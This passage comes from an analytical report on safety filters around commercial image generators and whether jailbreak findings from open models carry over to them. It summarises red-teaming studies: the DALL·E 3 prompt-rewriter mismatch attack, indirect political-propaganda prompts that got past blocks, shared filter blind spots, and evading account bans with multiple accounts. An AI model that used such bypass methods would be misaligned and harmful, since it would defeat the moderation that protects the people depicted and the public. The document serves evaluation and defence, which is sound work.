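Both benchmarks tested filters one at a time. A commercial service runs several checks in a row, and each stops different kinds of attack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the checks around the image generator the company released in April 2026 and gives results for two of those checks.

### One forbidden request, stage by stage

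Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague to ChatGPT and asks for an undressed version. Seven of the nine open editing models that AI Forensics tested complied with a plain request of this kind. ChatGPT could apply four checks to the request.

**The chat model.** The user sends the request to a chat model, which decides whether to call the image generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers an earlier image generator, calls the chat model's refusals the "first line of defense". The Images 2.0 card does not list these refusals as a separate stage, so it is unclear how much they contribute in the newer product.

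A chat model would probably refuse the example and should stop most other plain requests, which are the easiest findings to get from an unfiltered open model. Nonsense strings that exploit one open model's text encoder are unlikely to work if a language model rewrites the prompt. A request that reads as harmless could get through.

Before sending a request to the generator, OpenAI runs **text classifiers** to check whether the request breaks the company's policy. These can catch openly forbidden wording that the chat model let through. They are less effective against ordinary-looking prompts that lead to forbidden pictures, like the Lexica prompts that text detectors rated as safe.

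**Input check.** A "safety reasoning model", trained by OpenAI to reason about its policies, then examines all the text and pictures going into the generator. In the example, it would check both the photograph and the request to undress the person. Most red teaming of open models uses text alone, so for those findings this stage only checks the words again. It matters more for findings about image editing, where a harmless photograph and a vaguely worded request may be harmful only in combination. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* explicitly lists a combined analysis of pictures and prompts, but the 2.0 card does not.

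**Check of the finished image.** The same reasoning model examines the image before the user sees it. This check is the main obstacle to prompts that look innocent but produce obviously forbidden images. An image can still get through if the violation is hard to recognise or if the model was not trained to look for that kind of harm.

If the monitor correctly blocks an image at this stage, the underlying weakness has still carried over.

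### The results for ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI tested the system with 3,112 prompts written to produce images that violate its policies, covering every kind of harm it tracks. An automatic grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. It then checked whether each layer would have caught the violating images. It tested both the standard mode and "thinking mode", which reasons about a request and can use tools before generating an image.

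| Result | Share of | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating images produced | all images | 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) | 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | violating images | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image layer | violating images | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | violating images | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both layers | violating images | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
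| Missed by both layers | all images | 27 (0.9%) | 58 (0.8%) |

Thinking mode has more images because it produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect enough of them.

The two layers were scored separately on the same violating images, but in use the prompt layer acts first. In standard mode, it would have stopped 529 of the 685 violations, leaving 156. The image layer would have caught 129 of those, or 83%, and 27 would have reached the user. The table's 87.3% includes many images that would never have reached the image layer, because the prompt layer would have blocked the request.

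OpenAI reports that 99.1% of the images in standard mode were either harmless or caught. Most of these were harmless. The grader found nothing wrong with 2,427 of the 3,112 images, and the filters caught another 658. The harmless images may reflect safety training, or some of the prompts may have been too weak to produce a violation.

The choice of denominator also affects how the two modes compare on safety. The filters missed 12.5% of violating images in thinking mode and 3.9% in standard mode. But thinking mode produced far fewer violating images, so the share of all images that were violating and uncaught was almost the same in both modes. OpenAI attributes the lower number of violations to training, which makes the model try to turn a forbidden request into a safe one. A prompt that worked on an open model could therefore fail in thinking mode without any filter blocking it.

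These figures give some support to the view that moderation hides weaknesses without removing them. In standard mode, more than a fifth of the images from the test prompts broke OpenAI's rules before filtering, so the generator evidently can still make many kinds of images that OpenAI does not want users to get. However, the test does not show whether open models share these weaknesses, because OpenAI did not take its prompts from red teaming of those models.

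The 0.9% figure comes from a fixed set of prompts that nobody revised in response to blocks, so it doesn't estimate what a determined attacker would achieve. As OpenAI points out, it also isn't the share of ordinary traffic that is harmful. Even switching to a different fixed set changes the result. In its tests for the next version, OpenAI found that Images 2.0 let through a violating image for 1.64% of prompts.

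The card also gives no separate result for uploaded pictures, such as the photograph in the example. It describes separate checks of the request, the inputs and the finished image, but reports results only for a "prompt layer" and an "image layer".

### When layers share a blind spot

Developers use several layers because one can catch what another misses. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

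Now suppose that 5% of harmful requests fall in a blind spot that all three layers share, and that the layers still miss 10% of the others independently. The share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 5.1%.

About 51 times as many requests get through as before, nearly all of them because of the blind spot. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would barely help, since 5.0% would still get through. A fourth layer that missed 10% of requests but did not share the blind spot would let only 0.5% through.

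A red team that found the blind spot could aim all its requests at it and report a success rate near 100%, while the company, testing with a broad sample of harmful requests, would report 5.1%. Both numbers would be right, because the company would be measuring how the system handles that sample and the red team would be measuring what someone can do after discovering the weakness.

An open model is only useful for finding such a blind spot if the tester puts similar filters around it.

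The Images 2.0 results allow a rough check for shared blind spots. In standard mode, the prompt layer missed 22.8% of violating images and the image layer missed 12.7%. If the misses were independent, 2.9% of the violating images, or about 20, would have gotten past both layers, but 27 did. The difference could be chance, though only barely, and a shared blind spot covering about 1.5% of the violating images would also explain it. In thinking mode, 12.5% got past both layers, compared with the 12.0% expected if the misses were independent. On these prompts, the two layers seem to have failed almost independently.

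The check counted an image as violating only if the automatic grader flagged it. If the grader and both layers all fail to recognise a certain kind of violation, those images are left out of the 685, and the check cannot detect the shared failure. Human review of a random sample of the 2,427 supposedly harmless images would help to rule this out.

### Mismatches between components

Layers can also create weaknesses when they interpret the same request differently. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) studied this in two of OpenAI's earlier generators, DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, using differences in response time to infer where the filters were. The results are now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has retired both models.

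DALL·E 2 relied on lists of blocked terms. DALL·E 3 added a language model that rewrote each prompt in more detail before the generator received it. OpenAI did this partly to get better pictures. Villa and colleagues found that the rewriting also made harmful prompts milder, so it worked as a safety layer even when the system did not refuse anything.

The researchers sent the same 84 adversarial prompts to DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. Both services accepted 47 and rejected 18. DALL·E 3 accepted eight that DALL·E 2 had rejected, and rejected 11 that DALL·E 2 had accepted. The decisions therefore differed for 19 of the 84 prompts (23%), even though the same company made both services. These figures measure only whether success at getting past the filters carries over, because an accepted prompt did not necessarily produce a forbidden image.

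Villa and colleagues also found that DALL·E 3's language model and the encoder that guided its generator sometimes interpreted the same phrase differently. The language model could classify a rewritten prompt as safe while the generator drew something else. They used this mismatch to develop a successful attack and reported the vulnerability to OpenAI in October 2024.

A red team testing a bare open model could not have found this weakness, because the model has no language model in front of it that could interpret a prompt differently from the encoder. Extra layers usually make existing attacks less effective, but they can also enable new ones. A good result on the bare generator therefore doesn't guarantee that the complete service is safe.

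Language models also introduce some randomness. Villa and colleagues note that DALL·E 3's language model could refuse a prompt on one attempt and accept it on another. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a prompt does not carry over.

One recommendation is that companies adopt shared, openly evaluated safety tools instead of each building secret ones. More people could then examine the tools and fix their faults, and small companies would get better protection than they could build alone. But any remaining fault would exist in many services, so a finding from one would be more likely to carry over to the others.

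### Google's stack and what companies keep secret

Google documents a similar sequence for the Gemini image models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform. The model may refuse and explain in text that it cannot make the image. Otherwise, one filter may block the prompt or another may block the result.

Google also lists its filter categories, with codes for sexual content, violence and hate in both prompts and images. The codes for dangerous content, toxic language and personal information apply only to prompts, although broader categories such as "prohibited content" also apply to images and may cover some of the same material. A prompt that produces harmful images on an open model could therefore have to pass two filters or mainly one, depending on the harm.

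Google builds some of its protection into the model itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, mentions filtered training data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as filters in the product. It says that specialist teams red-teamed the model but gives no safety results. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured a low success rate on this service, but the card does not show how much of that comes from the weights and how much from the filters.

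OpenAI is more open about results than Google, but neither company publishes the thresholds of its current image filters, the data it used to train them, or the number of blocked requests that leads to a ban. Google used to disclose more. *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes a setting that returned safety categories with confidence scores.

When OpenAI's API blocks a request, it can report to the developer whether the block came from the input or output stage, along with a broad category such as violence, according to OpenAI's *Image generation*. It does not return the classifiers' internal labels or scores.

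Knowing which stage blocked a prompt helps interpret the earlier example, in which 194 of 200 prompts failed on a commercial service. Suppose the service blocked 150 of the 194 at the input stage and 44 at the output stage. The 150 input blocks provide no evidence about the generator, because it may never have received those prompts. The 44 output blocks suggest that the generator drew pictures the monitor classified as forbidden, so the weakness may well have carried over. The tester still cannot see those pictures, and some of the blocks could be false alarms.

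### One model in several systems

The checks around a commercial model also depend on how the customer accesses it. GPT-Image-2, for example, can be tested with its default "auto" moderation or with the looser "low" setting. Both settings use the same generator, but the system around it differs, so a success rate measured on one setting does not apply to the other, as the experiment with two thresholds around FLUX.2 illustrates.

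Developers can also choose whether to put a chat model in front of the generator. One of OpenAI's interfaces sends the prompt straight to the image model, so there is apparently no chat model that could refuse it. In another, a chat model handles the conversation and calls the image model as a tool.

This might explain a claim in the June 2026 audit by the detection vendor AI or Not that ChatGPT refused to make identity documents for minors in its app but not through its API. If the testers called ChatGPT's image generator directly, the app's chat model may account for the difference. AI or Not gives a similar explanation, saying that the moderation is in the interface and not in the model.

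The claim needs independent confirmation. AI or Not made only 75 attempts across 16 models, fewer than five per model on average, and it had to test some models through two interfaces. It judged the documents by whether they looked real to a person and did not try them on identity-verification systems. Its headline figure of 69 successes counts documents "of some quality", but only five of the models produced realistic ones.

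When OpenAI released gpt-image-1, it said the API version had the same safety guardrails as image generation in ChatGPT. This does not directly contradict the audit, which tested a later product. Both routes could also have identical filters while the chat model refuses requests on only one of them.

The app is not always stricter than the developer interface. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that GPT-Image-2 on the "low" setting rejected requests that ChatGPT always fulfilled. *Vertex API image safety might be bugged* reports that an ordinary magazine cover passed in Google's Gemini app but not through the Vertex API. These are single, unverified complaints, but they are a reason not to treat a test of the app as a lower or upper limit on what the developer interface allows.

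Google's customers can also change some filters. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the additional filters in the Gemini API are off by default, but developers cannot adjust the API's protections against core harms such as child abuse. The page describes Gemini in general, so the settings may affect images differently from text.

### Monitoring, rate limits and bans

The checks so far apply to one request at a time, but an operator can also review an account's behaviour over days or weeks. For images that might help someone make biological weapons, OpenAI combines automatic systems with human reviewers and sometimes suspends accounts that show a pattern of misuse. Much of this review happens after the user has received the image, so it doesn't reduce the success rate of a single prompt, though it can prevent the same person from making many more attempts.

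How much an account ban helps depends on how reliable the attack is. Suppose each prompt independently has a 3% chance of success. Someone who can send 100 prompts has a 95% chance of getting at least one forbidden image. If every failure is a blocked request and the operator closes the account after ten blocks in a row, the chance falls to 26%. With a 40% chance per prompt, the person would succeed within ten attempts 99.4% of the time, and the ban would hardly matter. Bans therefore add the most protection to services whose filters already work well.

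A patient attacker can open another account, so the 26% figure makes the protection look stronger than it is. OpenAI makes opening new accounts harder for developers by requiring some organisations to verify their identity before they use the GPT Image models.

When a developer builds an app on the API, thousands of people may send requests through that developer's account. OpenAI's *Create image* reference page describes an optional identifier that the developer can attach to each end user so that OpenAI's abuse detection can tell them apart. Without it, OpenAI may struggle to tell whether 50 forbidden requests came from one user or from 50.

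OpenAI compares uploaded pictures with a database of known child sexual abuse images. If even one upload is a confirmed match, OpenAI rejects it, reports it to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, and bans the account, according to its 2025 addendum. The comparison only recognises known images, so OpenAI uses classifiers to look for new ones.

Operators can also limit how quickly people make requests. In Villa and colleagues' study, ChatGPT told users who generated images too fast to wait a minute. This would be a minor nuisance to someone with ready-made prompts but a bigger obstacle to an automated search, which may need thousands of attempts to find a prompt that works.

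Villa and colleagues also suggest looking for signs of an automated attack, which often sends many similar requests, some blocked and some accepted, in a pattern unusual for an ordinary user. They acknowledge that a well-funded attacker can spread the requests over many accounts, and that keeping a detailed history of everyone's prompts threatens the privacy of innocent users.

Published success rates mostly don't reflect the effect of account monitoring. Villa and colleagues, for example, assume that an attacker can make unlimited requests, which leaves out any limits a provider might impose after noticing suspicious activity.

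### The price of strictness

A stricter filter also blocks more requests that the rules allow, which is called over-refusal. The 2025 addendum on 4o image generation is unusually informative about this because OpenAI tested the system with and without refusals by the chat model. The table shows the addendum's scores as failure rates.

| Test prompts | Unsafe images, filters only | Unsafe images, with chat-model refusals | Over-refusals, filters only | Over-refusals, with chat-model refusals |
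|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human red teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| From automated red teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red teamers' prompts, the chat model cut unsafe results by about a third but more than doubled over-refusals. On the prompts based on real-world use, it made little difference to either. Permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones are probably common in red-team conversations and rare in ordinary use. OpenAI does not explain why unsafe images were more common on the real-world prompts. It chose those prompts from across its safety categories, so 7.1% is not the rate for all ChatGPT image requests.

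The same trade-off occurs within a single classifier. When 4o image generation launched, OpenAI did not allow users to edit realistic photographs of children, and it tuned the classifier that recognised them to label doubtful cases as children. In a test, the classifier found 97% of 1,113 photographs of children, with a precision of 80%. These figures imply that it missed about 33 children and wrongly labelled about 270 other pictures as showing a child. Many people would accept that many false positives to protect children, but not to block cartoon violence.

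Over-refusal makes failed attacks harder to interpret. If a service refuses 14.4% of permitted requests that look suspicious, some reused prompts will fail even though they would have produced a harmless picture. A tester who counts every refusal as a successful defence will overestimate how well the service recognises harm.

OpenAI published no over-refusal rate for Images 2.0, so outsiders cannot tell how many permitted requests it blocks to catch 96.1% of violations. Blocking permitted requests can also prompt complaints. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user says that the filters had begun to block entire categories of clothing, which made the product useless for professional fashion work, and asks Google to restore the earlier behaviour. A company that loosens its filter in response to such complaints may also let through some of the attacks that the stricter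 filter had stopped.

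## Which harms carry over

Whether a finding carries over depends on the kind of harm, and first of all on whether the company behind the commercial generator forbids the image. A company may be stricter about some harms than others, so it might block nearly all nudity but still let through much of the violence, hate or forged documents that a tester can get from an open model.

### What each provider forbids

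Zhang and colleagues combined the usage policies of seven providers into their benchmark's six categories and 14 subcategories. Four of the policies cover particular image generators (DALL·E 3, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and FLUX), and the others come from Microsoft, Meta and Google.

| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Pornography | explicit, borderline |
| Violence | weapons and conflicts, bloody content |
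| Disturbing content | terrifying content, other |
| Illegal activities | drugs, illegal trade, theft and robbery, other |
| Copyright infringement | logos and other trademarks, cartoon characters |
| Political sensitivity | political figures, political metaphors |

The reasons for forbidding these images differ. According to Zhang and colleagues, the first four categories offend users, copyright infringement exposes the company to lawsuits, and political images cause public controversy. A company that worries a lot about lawsuits and little about controversy could reasonably ban cartoon characters and allow political satire.

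A list of harms combined from several policies can be stricter than some of those policies. One of the benchmark's sample prompts asks for a surreal portrait of Donald Trump with his face obscured. Drawing it is a violation only on a service that forbids satirical portraits of politicians. If a service that forbids them and a service that allows them both draw it, a tester who counts both pictures as successful attacks will report that the finding carried over, although only one service broke its own rules.

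Some definitions of harm are broader still. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines one of its 11 harm categories as content related to the treatment, prevention or diagnosis of disease, and gives vaccination as an example. Its political category includes elections, voting and protests. Taken literally, these definitions cover a poster about flu shots and a drawing of a polling station, both of which most services would presumably produce.

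### Nudity and other visible harms

Much of the evidence on carry-over concerns nudity. Kharlapenko and colleagues chose it for their main comparison because every service they tested prohibits it and people agree on it more than on other harms. These are good reasons, but they also make nudity unusual among harms.

Open models differ much more on pornography than on weapons and conflicts. Zhang and colleagues ran their risky prompts on eight open models without external filters. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a risky image for 97.6% of the explicit pornography prompts, compared with 20.8% for PixArt-alpha. For weapons and conflicts, the rate was between 83.0% and 97.1% for all eight models. PixArt-alpha's training data may have contained little nudity, but it evidently contained enough violence for the model to produce bloody images for 91.2% of the relevant prompts.

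A nudity finding could therefore fail to carry over even between two unmoderated open models, while a weapons finding would probably hold on all eight models. The comparison is slightly biased towards finding carry-over, because the researchers kept only prompts that had worked on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.

Safety training can also work much better on one harm than on another. When Zhang and colleagues applied a fine-tuning method called TRCE to Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rate for explicit pornography fell from 97.6% to 3.2%, but the rate for illegal activities fell only from 73.7% to 40.1%.

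Results on commercial services also vary by type of harm. Kharlapenko and colleagues used their attack to search for self-injury, graphic violence, hate and suicide on three services. The automatic judge flagged too many images for people to check them all, so the team multiplied the attack's success rate, as measured by the judge, by the judge's precision on a sample that people had labelled. On DALL·E 3, for example, the judge counted 69.9% of the hate prompts as successful, and 47% of the flagged images in the sample were real violations, giving an adjusted rate of 32.9%.

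| Harm | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% (checked in full by people) | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

In the first stage of the search, the human-confirmed rate for nudity was between 1.5% and 5.7% on these services. The rate for hate on GPT-Image-2 was about 20 times its rate for nudity, and the rate for self-injury on Nano Banana 2 was about eight times its rate for nudity.

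No service was the strictest for every harm. GPT-Image-2 had the lowest rates for nudity and suicide, DALL·E 3 for self-injury and violence, and Nano Banana 2 for hate. Self-injury prompts almost never worked on DALL·E 3 but worked much more often on Google's model, so that finding did not carry over. This may be because Google's documented filter codes for dangerous content apply only to prompts, although other filters could cover self-injury.

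The individual numbers are much less certain than the nudity results. A single annotator labelled the hate and suicide samples from the two newer services, and each precision estimate is based on 30 images. For hate on GPT-Image-2, sampling error alone means the adjusted rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 39%.

The adjustment also corrects for false alarms but not for missed violations. In the calibration test on DALL·E 3, the judge detected 37% of the real suicide violations. If it missed the same share during the search, the true rate would be about 27% rather than 10.1%.

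Some comparisons are harder because the searches differed. The team's usual prompt-writing model found too few violations for self-injury and violence on DALL·E 3, so the team replaced it with another. The low rates for those two categories may therefore understate how resistant DALL·E 3 was to the method used elsewhere in the table. The searches for hate and suicide were also shorter than those for nudity, which makes the high rates for hate more striking.

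The weak agreement among the annotators is a more basic problem. Kharlapenko and colleagues give the example of a red liquid that looks like blood until the viewer notices harmless objects around it. Two companies could have the same written rule against graphic violence and still disagree about that picture. Because the annotators' agreement was weak, the team does not use these four harms to rank attack methods.

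Even with these doubts, labelling alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 47% for self-injury and 5.7% for nudity on the same service. The figures show that the commercial filters stopped much less of some harms than of others, and a reused prompt is more likely to succeed where the filters stop less. The figures are not carry-over rates, however.

### Images that are harmful for what they enable

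The harms discussed so far are all visible in the image. A forged bank record or a clear diagram of a dangerous procedure may contain nothing shocking, but harm comes from how someone uses it. In *FVH-Bench*, an October 2026 preprint, Zhu, Liu and colleagues call this functional visual harm and test how commercial generators respond to requests for it.

The researchers distinguish five ways in which such an image can support harm:

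- action enablement: helping people plan or carry out something dangerous
- evidence fabrication: false records, credentials or other apparent proof
- interface simulation: imitations of apps, websites or online conversations that support deception or abuse
- authority mimicry: misleading information that appears to come from an institution or a professional
- persuasive packaging: harmful content designed to appeal to a particular audience, such as a cheerful cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medicines.

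The researchers combined these functions with ten subject areas, including financial fraud, medical misinformation, weapons and hate. AI agents based on GPT-5.4 drafted 750 prompts. Five people reviewed each prompt that passed the automatic checks, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed that it had a clear harmful purpose, the right labels and consistent wording. This left 669 prompts.

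Zhu and colleagues sent the same prompts to 11 generators from OpenAI, xAI, Google, ByteDance and Alibaba. They recorded how often each one refused, then had three AI models score the images from 1 to 5 on two measures. The "harm realised" score measures how fully the image shows the harmful content the prompt asked for. The "usability" score measures how well the image would serve its harmful purpose, for instance whether its text is readable.

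| Generator | Refused | Harm realised | Usability | Images with harm realised above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.38% | 4.93 | 4.20 | 94.62% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 3.59% | 4.91 | 4.14 | 91.69% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 2.99% | 4.59 | 3.84 | 62.48% |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 2.84% | 4.67 | 3.91 | 70.55% |
| Nano Banana (original) | 2.69% | 3.93 | 3.67 | 24.81% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54% | 4.84 | 4.06 | 85.56% |
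| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54% | 4.37 | 3.73 | 38.44% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1.94% | 4.56 | 3.87 | 58.56% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.05% | 4.76 | 4.18 | 78.62% |
| Wan 2.7 Image Pro | 0.90% | 3.83 | 3.53 | 21.97% |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45% | 3.68 | 3.46 | 16.62% |

The average refusal rate was 2.45%. GPT-Image-2 refused most often, but it rejected only 36 of the 669 requests. It also had the highest harm scores, so it produced the most useful harmful images when it complied.

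GPT-Image-2 was far stricter about nudity, where even a specialised search rarely succeeded. Here, by contrast, a fixed set of requests, with no revisions after refusals, got an image about 95% of the time.

The result also differs from OpenAI's own test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, in which violations got past both layers for only 0.9% of images in standard mode. The two tests used different prompts, so both results can be right. OpenAI's filters may fail to recognise these images, or its rules may allow more of them than Zhu and colleagues would. A poster with bad medical advice is a less obvious violation than a forged credential. The benchmark does not compare each image with the provider's own policy, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

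The AI judges seem to have been fairly reliable. On 300 images that three people also scored, the AI and human scores differed by an average of 0.20 to 0.35 points, depending on the measure. Other people compared 100 of the images with text versions of the same material and rated the images as more useful for all five functions. The gap was largest for false evidence and simulated interfaces, where much of the usefulness comes from how the document looks.

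Usability varied by function, from 3.57 for false evidence, which has to withstand inspection, to 4.09 for persuasive packaging such as posters, which only has to be attractive and readable.

Zhu and colleagues also found that generators that followed the prompts more closely scored higher for harm, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across the 11 models. Part of this correlation comes from the test design, because every prompt asks for something harmful and an image that follows its prompt closely will nearly always contain more of the requested harm. But better text and layout also make a false record more convincing.

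An old open model that cannot draw legible text will fail to produce a usable false record, and a tester could mistake this failure for safety. The result would not carry over to a commercial generator that writes text well.

The researchers then tested whether existing safety classifiers could recognise the images. They used 500 that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images of similar types, such as ordinary diagrams and records. Five dedicated detectors found between 1.6% and 44.0% of the harmful images when given only the picture. Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, found 14.6% from the picture alone and 43.0% when also given the prompt. This suggests that an image's purpose is often clearer from the request than from the picture.

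General-purpose models did better. GPT-5.4 found 62.6% of the harmful images with a general safety policy covering the ten subject areas, and 90.8% with the researchers' own method. For each harmful function, that method checks whether the relevant content is present, whether the harm is substantial, and whether the visual presentation supports it. It also allows for exceptions, such as context that makes the image harmless.

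The method would probably score below 90.8% in a real service. The researchers organised both the prompts and the detector around the same five functions, so new kinds of harm could be harder to catch. The method flagged none of the 200 harmless images, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a service that makes millions of harmless diagrams and records would block many of them.

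These results show a gap in what commercial services cover, but they do not measure carry-over, because Zhu and colleagues ran no matched test of open models with and without filters. An ordinary request for a false record would probably succeed both on a capable open model and on most of these services, as the identity-document audit also suggests. If so, the first view would be right about this kind of harm because commercial moderation rarely blocks such requests.

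### Political images

Filters can also block the obvious form of a harm well but block other forms poorly. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* describes a January 2026 study of misleading pictures of real politicians, such as elected leaders holding extremist symbols. The researchers wrote 240 prompts about 36 public figures and tested them through the standard web interfaces of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which all used OpenAI's gpt-image-1 generator.

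The services blocked all 240 requests when the researchers made them directly. Indirect versions of the same requests succeeded in up to 86% of cases on one interface and in 68% and 76% on the other two. Success rates stayed high for politicians from several countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany.

Direct requests copied from an open-model study would have shown a carry-over rate of zero. The generator could apparently draw the scenes, but the filters blocked only the direct wording. All three interfaces used the same generator, so the difference between 68% and 86% probably comes from the surrounding systems. Help Net Security does not say who or what judged the images, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

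The researchers also tested defences against the attack, one of which reduced its success rate to about 14–18%. A strict instruction to the system stopped the attack completely, but in some cases the system then rejected every harmless political request they tested. Companies find it harder to be strict about political deception than about nudity, possibly because a nudity filter can usually ignore who is in the picture, while a political filter has to distinguish propaganda from satire, news illustration and ordinary campaign material.

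### When nobody is attacking

Some failures happen without an attacker, as when harmless-looking Lexica prompts led to harmful pictures. *ART* (2024) was an early attempt to find such prompts automatically. It used one fine-tuned model to suggest changes based on each picture and another to rewrite the prompt. Four text detectors then checked that the prompts were harmless, and six image detectors checked for unsafe pictures.

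On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an average of 56.25% of ART's prompts passed the text detectors and led to at least one flagged picture in five attempts. The rate was similar on Stable Diffusion 2.1 (57.87%) and higher on Stable Diffusion XL (63.31%). On Stable Diffusion 1.5, violence was the easiest harm to produce, at 72.55%, and sexual content was the hardest, at 48.63%.

ART searched for prompts that would go wrong, so these rates don't measure how often harmful pictures appear by accident. Its comparison with ordinary photo captions is closer to normal use. Of 248 harmless captions, 16 (6.45%) led to a flagged picture. Even this rate is probably too high, because each caption had 30 chances to cause a false alarm (five pictures, each checked by six detectors). An error rate of 0.2% per check would be enough to flag about 6% of captions.

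In case studies, *ART* also got unsafe images from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney with harmless-looking prompts, despite their filters. These cases show that such failures were possible on commercial services, but not how common they were. Kharlapenko and colleagues later tried ART's models on their local FLUX.2 setup at the strict moderation threshold and found no violations that people confirmed.

Ma and colleagues provide more recent figures, from September 2026. Their method starts with innocent prompts and revises them over 20 rounds, using feedback from an AI judge. They tested four open models and one commercial service, the Stable Diffusion API. They counted an attack on the commercial service as successful if it accepted the prompt and a judge flagged at least one of three pictures.

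The success rate for the commercial service varied widely across the three judges. It was 50.45% with Gemma, 38.00% with LLaVA Guard, and 1.15% with Google's SafeSearch. SafeSearch is mainly designed to detect adult and violent content, so it would miss much of what the researchers were looking for.

Three human annotators checked pictures from the open models only. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Gemma's rate was 57.83%, but at least two of the three annotators confirmed only 12.0% of a sample. On FLUX.1 schnell, the figures were 58.71% and 11.0%. If Gemma's rate is equally inflated on the commercial service, the confirmed rate there would be around 10%, but this estimate is rough because the annotators judged single pictures while Gemma's rate allowed three per prompt.

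Success varied so much by harm that the separate results are more useful than the average. As judged by Gemma, the new method succeeded on the commercial service 77.0% of the time for hate but only 15.5% of the time for sexual content. The four attack methods that Ma and colleagues compared averaged 53% for hate and 18% for sexual content, the lowest of all 11 harms. ART reached 31.5% on sexual content, so the new method's low rate there partly reflects the choice of attack.

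This fits the pattern on the larger services, where nudity was also harder to get than hate. It is weaker evidence about innocent users than it appears, because some of the published prompts from the commercial service openly describe blood and suffering. The researchers treat these prompts as benign because the service accepted them. The study also includes individual pictures from DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen 3, but no success rates for either.

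Cultural differences make these harms harder to count. *ART* notes that mostly North Americans labelled the training data for one of its image detectors, three researchers from Asia labelled the data for two others, and the two groups sometimes disagreed. A picture that one group finds harmless may offend another, so an operator with users around the world cannot satisfy everyone with one threshold.

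Stereotypes need a different kind of test because the bias may be visible only across many images. One picture of a male doctor is unobjectionable, but a generator that produces a man for 95 of 100 requests for "a doctor" is biased. Neither ART nor Ma and colleagues measured this kind of bias. Ma and colleagues include stereotypes in their definition of hate but don't report results for them separately.

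A filter that examines one picture at a time cannot detect a bias toward stereotypes, so adding one to an open model would not remove the bias. Stereotypes may therefore carry over more easily than nudity between systems trained on similar pictures. A commercial service could still change the result by rewriting prompts before they reach the generator, for example by varying the people they describe.

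## How long a finding lasts and how to test carry-over

Each update to a commercial service may invalidate earlier findings, and two careful tests of the same update can disagree. In autumn 2026, White Circle reported that new image models from OpenAI and Google were easier to break than their predecessors, while OpenAI's own test found slightly fewer unsafe images from its new models.

### Two tests of one upgrade

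EURweb, citing Startup Fortune, reports that White Circle's October follow-up found higher success rates for nudity on newer models. The rate rose from 9.5% on Google's Nano Banana 2 to 20.7% on Nano Banana 2.1, and from 3.3% on GPT-Image-2 to 7.8% on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. The figures for the older models match the human-verified rates that Kharlapenko and colleagues published in September. Their preprint does not cover the newer models, so the figures for those are second-hand.

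OpenAI published its test results in the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, dated 8 September 2026. The release includes two models, Flare and Sunburst. OpenAI recommends Flare for fast everyday generation and Sunburst when precise editing matters most (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*). OpenAI gave both models and the older Images 2.0 the same prompts, which were written to produce forbidden images. The table shows how often an unsafe image would have reached the user, next to White Circle's rates for the OpenAI models.

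| Model | White Circle, nudity | OpenAI, all harms | OpenAI, sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (Images 2.0) | 3.3% | 1.64% | 2.07% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% | 1.41% | 1.04% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst | not reported | 1.09% | 0.52% |

OpenAI's test is too small to contradict White Circle's. It found no statistically significant differences in unsafe images between versions. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, with four getting through on Images 2.0, two on Flare and one on Sunburst. With counts this low, Flare's true rate on such prompts could be about 3.5 times that of Images 2.0, or far below it. White Circle measured a 2.4-fold increase, which is within that range.

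The two tests also scored prompts differently. White Circle counted a prompt as successful if any of three images broke the rule, while OpenAI recorded one outcome per prompt. If the three images were independent, White Circle's rates would correspond to about 1.1% per image on GPT-Image-2 and 2.7% on Flare. OpenAI's figures for sexual content are close enough to these that chance could explain the gaps, although the prompts were different.

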